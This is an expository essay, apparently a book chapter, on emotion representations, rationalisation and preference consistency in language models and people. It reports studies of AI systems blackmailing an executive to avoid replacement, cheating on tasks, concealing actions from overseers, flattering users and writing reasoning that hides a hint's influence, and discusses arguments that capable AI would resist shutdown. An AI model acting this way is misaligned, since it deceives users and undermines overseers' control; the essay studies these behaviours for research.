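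In the blackmail test, the model played an AI assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex reads in the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone. The table gives the results for this scenario and for the list task, at a strength of 0.05:

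| | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmailed the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The emotion didn't always appear in the text. With "desperate" added, the model cheated on the list task in orderly, professional prose, so anyone judging its state from the text would have missed the emotion's influence. With "calm" subtracted, by contrast, its output included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

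Pleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then justified itself calmly. Adding a little "angry" also increased blackmail, but at a strength of 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over the executive. This recalls Simon's view that emotion disrupts a person's response when it is too intense, though strong steering may just push a model into states its training didn't prepare it for.

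Calm is not always an improvement either. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" representation made Sonnet 4.5 give in to users and flatter them more, and subtracting it made the model harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a sealed, dated painting. With "loving" added, it told the user to paint hopeful scenes and called the ability a gift.

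Emotion in a user's message can have a similar effect without any steering. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* tested six commercial models, giving each the same facts in a neutral or a distressed tone.

In the 2026 paper, the distressed tone raised the average score for endorsing a premature decision from 27.9 to 41.8 when a second AI model did the scoring. The effect was large for two Gemini models, but Claude Opus showed no clear change.

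### No sign of a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments don't address whether it does.

They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They reflect the user's emotion while the user is speaking and the assistant's while it replies. The same vectors also represent the emotions of characters in a story, so none of them is specific to the assistant.

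The researchers looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including in dialogues where the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

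According to one theory, a person's mood is an average of recent surprises that the brain carries forward. A language model may not need to carry one forward, because attention lets it consult the earlier text at every step. In two versions of one example, a user wrote that their marriage had lately been either "really hard" or "really good", then added the same sentence about planning an anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was more active in the "good" version, both during that sentence and just before the assistant's reply. If the model has anything like a mood, the record of it may be in the conversation itself.

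### Emotions or situations

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), two psychologists who study emotion, argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the term "functional emotions" claims too much. In their view, an emotion must interpret a situation and then reorganise how a person deals with it, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. On reorganisation, they object that the steps of the computation are the same whatever the emotion, and that Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's output, not how its processing changed.

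They add that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion in people, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept than like fear. This argument is weaker than it sounds because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average is a single pattern however much the individual cases differ. The objection about processing is better, but a fixed sequence of steps isn't enough to prove it. A von Neumann machine goes through the same cycle for every instruction, yet a conditional transfer can still send it down a completely different path.

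Anthropic used emotion vectors again in its April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Peiris (2026) examined the results in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* In tests that allowed destructive actions, vectors for pleasant emotions made these actions more common, while vectors for unpleasant emotions made the model stop and think. A change in how long a system deliberates is at least part of what Goldenberg and Gross asked for.

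Peiris suggests instead that the vectors may track situations, such as having few options left or having a clear way forward, and pick up emotion only because people describe those situations in emotional words. A vector for the character trait "perfectionist" also made the model more careful. On a task with an unprovable statement, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. Activation of the "satisfied" vector then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris also finds it odd that adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 produced such composed cheating if desperation was the cause.

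Some of this evidence would apply equally well to people. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and their fear also depends on how they see their situation. Peiris finds it suspicious that unpleasant emotions prevent destructive acts in one test and precede cheating in another, but fear and anger have different effects in people too. She replies, reasonably, that a theory is hard to refute if each result can be explained by a different emotion.

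Her proposed test would help. Mythos Preview sometimes hid what it had done, for example by widening a margin of error to make a result look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with another method, which breaks a model's activity into many learned features, and found features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors were inactive in the same episodes, a developer who monitored only for desperation would miss those episodes.

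Another worry is that adding any vector at all might disturb a model enough to make it misbehave. The blackmail test is some evidence against this, because "calm" had the opposite effect to "desperate" at the same strength. Outsiders can't repeat that test exactly, because Anthropic has not released Sonnet 4.5's weights.

### Reasoning towards a hinted answer

A chain of thought looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, but it can also be a justification for an answer that came from somewhere else. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the question's formatting that marked one choice as correct, or an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model itself. They sorted the results by comparing each model's two answers:

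| Answer without the hint | Hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

The models ran at temperature 0, so the hint almost certainly caused any change of answer. The earlier answer was the most effective hint, and the label was the least effective. Models switched answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a calculation leaves less room for a plausible argument for a different answer.

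Mirtaheri and Belkin then excluded the cases where the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and trained classifiers on the models' internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, a classifier could predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could after reading the whole chain of thought. A classifier that used activity from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. Other classifiers could identify the hinted choice at the start of the reasoning and again near the end, but hardly at all in the middle.

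Following a hint can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a model gives answer A a 50 per cent chance, B 30, and C and D 10 each. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise names a wrong answer at random, says B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is correct is now

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.067) ≈ 84%

A rational agent would switch to B. But an argument for B that doesn't mention the expert is misleading, because readers will take that argument to be the reason for the switch.

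"Motivated" may also not be the right word. In Kunda's sense, a motive is a wish about the conclusion, and this experiment does not show that the models had one. A classifier might be able to predict a switch from only the hinted choice and the choice the model was already leaning towards. Finding both in a model's activity would be useful for monitoring it, but would not show that the model wished to reach a particular conclusion.

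The strong effect of an earlier answer has a parallel in people, who often shift their opinion towards a position they have agreed to argue for. PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt had let it choose which side to argue. In people, tension seems to cause this shift. A language model may shift for a simpler reason, which is that its training rewards it for continuing a text consistently.

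### Human experiments repeated on models

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 that had involved 8,558 people. They replaced the human responses with 3,574 generated by ten models from five companies. They call these models "base" because the prompt gave them no character to play, but the models had all their usual training as assistants.

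In one of the original experiments, people read about an American energy law and said how much they supported it. Some had been told they would have to justify their choice of party, which gave them a directional goal, and they moved towards their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them an accuracy goal, and their opinions did not change.

The researchers compared models with people using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of experimental conditions that a model and the people ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment. Only three of the 22 values that the researchers could calculate were both positive and statistically significant. The other 18 combinations of model and experiment,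 including all of those with Claude Haiku 4.5, have no value because the models declined to give an opinion too often.

These results are good evidence that such models are poor substitutes for survey participants, but weaker evidence that models don't engage in motivated reasoning. A warning that you will have to justify your party gives you a directional goal only if you have a party. Tau measures whether a model reproduces the whole human pattern, and a model could be biased in a different pattern. Most of the models were also small or already old. The 44 or more responses to each prompt came from one set of weights, so they differed mainly through the random choice of tokens, not through differences in upbringing, knowledge and loyalty like those among people.

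### Models with political personas

The results differ when the prompt gives the model a persona, a description of someone to play, such as a conservative voter. Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) gave eight models personas and showed them the kind of table about gun control that Kahan's participants had misread. Models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer fit the persona's politics.

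Other studies find similar shifts in opinion. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Left-wing and right-wing personas made the models' endorsements more polarised, especially for those messages. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models and 200,000 invented personas, and reports that larger models shifted further.

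Not every model responds this way. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same answers when judging which political tweets were offensive from the viewpoints of different personas. Some models that write out their reasoning separated the viewpoints clearly, though small ones had trouble.

These results differ less from those of Pate and colleagues than they seem to. An assistant without a persona has not been assigned a party to defend, and its training may have taught it to avoid taking sides. A persona specifies whose views to express, and the model's training data includes a great deal of writing by people with those views. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found signs of that learning inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, she identified a direction in the model's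 activity that separates Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945. Amplifying or removing it shifted what the model wrote, much as the emotion vectors did in Claude.

A model that misreads a table while playing a partisan may be following its prompt correctly. If the prompt asks for a conservative voter's answer, and conservative voters tend to get this table wrong, the wrong answer is an accurate imitation. Dash and colleagues found that prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed, but this doesn't rule out imitation, because the persona was still in the prompt and the model had two instructions to reconcile. Classifiers like those of Mirtaheri and Belkin could help distinguish imitation from motivated reasoning. If a classifier could recover the correct reading of the table from the model's internal activity while the persona gave the wrong one, the model would have worked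 out the right answer and written another, unlike a person who stops at the first welcome answer and never works out the right one.

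## Testing people and language models against the axioms of rational choice

A language model that misreads a table while role-playing a partisan may be reasoning badly, but its choices could still be consistent. Economists judge an agent by that consistency. In 1947, two years after von Neumann's report on the EDVAC, he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern defined it with four axioms and published a proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy them maximises expected utility.

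### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms apply to lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
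- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, when both come with the same lottery Z the rest of the time.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

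According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Utilities can be derived from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose the best holiday a woman can imagine is Rome, with a utility of 1, and the worst is staying at home, with a utility of 0. By the continuity axiom, some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, is as good to her as a sure week by the sea. If that chance is 70 per cent, the sea has a utility of 0.7. By the independence axiom, she can replace the sea with this 70 per cent chance of Rome in any gamble. An even chance of the sea or home is then as good as a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent chance of Rome, so she should choose it over any option with a utility of 0.3. Someone who dreads Rome can satisfy the axioms equally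 well.

### Money pumps

The man described earlier, who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, violates transitivity. Suppose he has a cup of tea and will pay 10p to exchange any drink for one he prefers. A trader offers him cocoa for the tea, then coffee for the cocoa, then tea for the coffee. He accepts each time and ends up with tea again, having paid 30p. The trader can repeat this until the man runs out of money. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many take it as a reason to think rational preferences must be transitive.

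The man could refuse the first trade if he foresaw the trades that would follow. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore published money pumps covering all four axioms that are meant to work even against agents who know every trade in advance.

Some people seem to have circular preferences. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered students gambles such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5, a 9 in 24 chance of $4.50 and an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Some students ignored small differences in probability and chose the larger prize, preferring $5 to $4.50 and $4.50 to $4. But they chose $4 over $5, because the difference in probability was too large to ignore. Such cycles may be rarer than they seem. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that much of the evidence also fits people whose preferences change from moment to moment but are transitive at any given time.

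### The Allais paradox

Violations of independence are better known. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of options, which are easiest to compare as prizes in a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
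| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B because it makes them millionaires for certain. They also choose 2B over 2A, because a 10 per cent chance of winning seems hardly worse than an 11 per cent chance and the prize is much larger.

No set of utilities fits both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A over 1B means that

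u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Choosing 2B over 2A means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

which is the opposite of the first result. In the table, 1A and 1B differ only in the first 11 tickets, and for those tickets they are identical to 2A and 2B. By independence, the prize that both options give for the other 89 tickets can't affect which is better.

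The statistician Leonard Savage made the usual choices when he first saw the problem. He then arranged the options by ticket, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his second choice. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong.

How often people choose this way depends on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the final probabilities instead of describing a gamble within a gamble. It tends to reverse when the risky option divides its probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

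A related pattern, the common ratio effect, appears with only two prizes. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the sure sum. When both probabilities were a quarter as large (25 and 20 per cent), 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. If u(0) is 0, preferring the sure sum means that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), so people who took the sure sum should also have preferred the 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

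Chance variation in people's choices could explain part of this effect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so someone who chooses somewhat randomly will be closer to 50–50 in the second pair. Suppose his choices follow the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. If he takes the sure 3,000 in 80 per cent of trials, he will take the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 in about 59 per cent. He will then make the two inconsistent choices that Kahneman and Tversky found 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 33 per cent of the time, and the opposite two 0.20 × 0.59 ≈ 12 per cent of the time, even though his utilities satisfy independence.

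For this reason, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues had people put values on lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that such valuations are biased too. They prove that a stricter test with paired choices is unbiased under the common models of random choice, and they still find the effect to be very common when they apply this test to existing data. Noise also can't easily explain Kahneman and Tversky's result, because it pulls a person's choices towards 50–50 and most of their participants went well past that.

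Kahneman and Tversky thought people were drawn to certainty. Stecher and two colleagues (2020) found little evidence of this in their experiments and concluded that people instead dislike the possibility of getting nothing. In Allais's first pair of options, only 1B carries that risk, while in the second pair both options do.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) removes the contradiction by including in each outcome what could have happened otherwise. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 is then a different outcome from getting nothing in a draw one would probably have lost anyway, so the terms in the algebra no longer cancel. This describes regret well, but the axioms rule out fewer choices as outcomes are allowed to include more.

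### Whether the violations are irrational

Kahneman and Tversky accepted expected utility as the right standard and regarded departures from it as mistakes that people would want to correct if they noticed them. Savage corrected his own when he noticed it. But when Tversky and Paul Slovic gave people written arguments for and against the independence axiom in 1974, most of those who had violated it did not change their choices.

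Herbert Simon had argued in 1955 that people can't meet this standard, since nobody can list every outcome of every option with its probability and utility. Someone selling a house doesn't know what offers will come later. She can set an acceptable price, take the first offer that meets it, and lower the price if none does. She might accept £300,000 on Monday and miss an offer of £320,000 that would have come on Tuesday. This is the satisficing described earlier, and it can be sensible even though it sometimes produces a worse result.

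The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it. In one experiment, 62 per cent of American students knew that San Diego was then larger than San Antonio. All the German students got it right, because most had heard only of San Diego, and people tend to hear more about large cities. In 2006 Gigerenzer, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed a similarly simple rule for gambles:

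1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the option with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option with the lower one.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger top prize.

In Allais's first pair, the worst outcomes are $1 million and nothing, so the first step picks 1A. In the second pair, both worst outcomes are nothing, with similar probabilities of 89 and 90 per cent, so the third step picks 2B. The rule also reproduces the cycle in Tversky's gambles, so a trader who knew about the cycle could exploit it. The rule works only for gambles of similar value, as its inventors accepted. When the values are very different, it can pick badly, such as a sure $11 over a 99 per cent chance of $100.

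Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) combined Simon's limits with the idea of maximising. In *Resource-rational analysis*, they proposed that the best way to decide is the one that maximises the expected utility of the resulting choice minus the cost of the thinking. Suppose a woman compares two options by imagining how they might turn out. Each imagined outcome favours the better option 70 per cent of the time and costs her 0.5 units of utility in time and effort, and she goes with the majority. The better option is worth either 10 or 100 units more than the other:

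| Outcomes imagined | Chance of choosing the better option | Net gain if it is worth 10 more | Net gain if it is worth 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5 | 70.0 − 0.5 = 69.5 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 7.8 − 1.5 = 6.3 | 78.4 − 1.5 = 76.9 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 8.4 − 2.5 = 5.9 | 83.7 − 2.5 = 81.2 |

When little is at stake, she should imagine one outcome and decide, although she will be wrong 30 per cent of the time and may choose differently tomorrow. With more at stake, she should think longer. The students in Nairobi did think longer when the stakes were high, but their answers barely improved. The theory may also be hard to test, because a researcher who can freely choose how much weight to give mental effort can make almost any behaviour look optimal. And saving effort doesn't convincingly explain why some people still make the Allais choices after reading the arguments.

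### The argument that AI systems will become consistent

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to satisfy the axioms even if people don't. They argue that a system with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, as the man with the tea does. In their view, developers, training and competition will tend to remove such waste, so a sufficiently capable system will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Many of them add that such a system would probably seek resources and resist being shut down, because both would help it reach almost any goal.

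Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to a history in which it always twitches and 0 to every other. Even the man with the tea is consistent if he values the swapping itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out the reasoning that the axioms rule out no behaviour, and so don't rule out behaviour with no goal in any ordinary sense. Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but the prediction then depends on how people build AI and little on the axioms.

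Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still identify a pressure, because systems that already care about outcomes in the world but pursue them inconsistently have a reason to pursue them more consistently. This seems right, though it doesn't show how strong the pressure is.

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Its proponents often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up with something worse than it could have had. He went through the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions.

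Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make the agent prefer it to the album. If the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, it might exchange both for the album, then exchange the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg without the dollar and keeps the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, even though they still violate completeness.

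This is a good argument against calling the result a theorem, but it is less clear that it changes the practical prediction, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it behaves as if it ranked the album above the egg alone. Some critics also think Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. But he is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking, so how consistent AI systems become is partly an empirical question.

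### Consistency in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ²:

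P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

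Critics ask how much such preferences depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, phrasing, spelling and labels, and GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. But they also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. This method treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between the options, even though its answers depend entirely on their position.

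Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this kind of dependence. They had 12 models choose between investments that differed in average return and risk, answering immediately without reasoning. On their scales, 1 means perfect consistency. When the two investments were identical, all five commercial models scored below 0.1 because they strongly favoured one position, which does no harm when the options are the same. But adding a third, plainly inferior investment also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, with scores from 0.12 to 0.92. (Economists call the requirement that such an addition make no difference the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) The models did much better on transitivity, scoring 0.86 or above, and always preferred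 an investment with a higher return and less risk. Their rankings were therefore fairly stable even though the strength of their preferences varied. This variation matters mostly when two options are close.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models' preferences stay consistent when an outcome is made better or worse. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A improves. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. Yet models chose the better version about 97 per cent of the time when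 asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly.

This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as failure. If dips occurred independently, an 8 per cent chance of one at each of the six steps would produce the average score (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.6). The result is therefore compatible with preferences that mostly change in the expected direction, and the researchers' other measures confirm that they do. It is stronger evidence against the claim that consistency simply grows with model size, because GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74 against 59 per cent) and without it (54 against 41).

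Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models that reasoned complied better with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Adding emotion, through a prompt or steering vectors, reduced compliance only slightly but could change choices a great deal. A small Qwen3 model normally took whichever option had the higher expected payoff, but almost never gambled when a prompt told it to be afraid. Fear changed this model's choices far more than their consistency, since always refusing to gamble can be perfectly consistent.

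Language models seem to be less consistent in their moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) had five models each choose between moral principles in 12 sets of short scenarios. In 36 of the 60 pairings of a model with a scenario set, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 pairings met a stricter test, which required the model to follow its ranking at least 90% of the time, and only GPT-5.2 did well on it.

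Rational agents also need consistent beliefs. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never made this kind of mistake in English. But when a probability should have moved in one direction as a quantity changed, their estimates moved the wrong way in 29 and 33 per cent of cases respectively.

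Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and could predict new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer, and preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging a model to do its best raised the figure to 76.8 per cent. A model trained to work hard regardless of reward might behave this way even if it had real preferences. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will work towards the outcomes it chooses on a questionnaire.

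### Systematic and random errors

A system can also fail by behaving erratically, without pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its answers average 10, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

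They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because hard questions take longer, they also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest.

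Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over many steps unless something corrects it, much as rounding errors do in von Neumann's argument from precision. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

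That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error falls from 8 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, so they show how a model's mistakes vary, not whether it has stable preferences of its own. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting systematic error could dominate as other errors shrink.

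### Consistent choice, good reasoning and good goals

A retired woman might hire any of three people to manage her savings. The first always ranks funds by the commission he expects to earn, which he estimates from his horoscope. His choices are consistent, but his reasoning is poor and his goal is bad. The second calculates every risk correctly but wants to divert the money to her friends. She would rather pay Ann than Bob, Bob than Carl, and Carl than Ann, so she reasons well about the funds but has inconsistent preferences and a bad goal. The third wants the woman to live in comfort, but he misjudges the risks and keeps moving her money round the same three funds, paying a fee each time. His goal is good, but his reasoning is poor and his choices are inconsistent.

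GPT-4o may be a real example of consistent choice with bad goals. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from its answers about different numbers of people that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These values appeared only when the researchers combined many choices, and the model's answer to a direct question might contradict them. Making such a model more consistent would not improve its values, and if it acted on them, it would do so more reliably.
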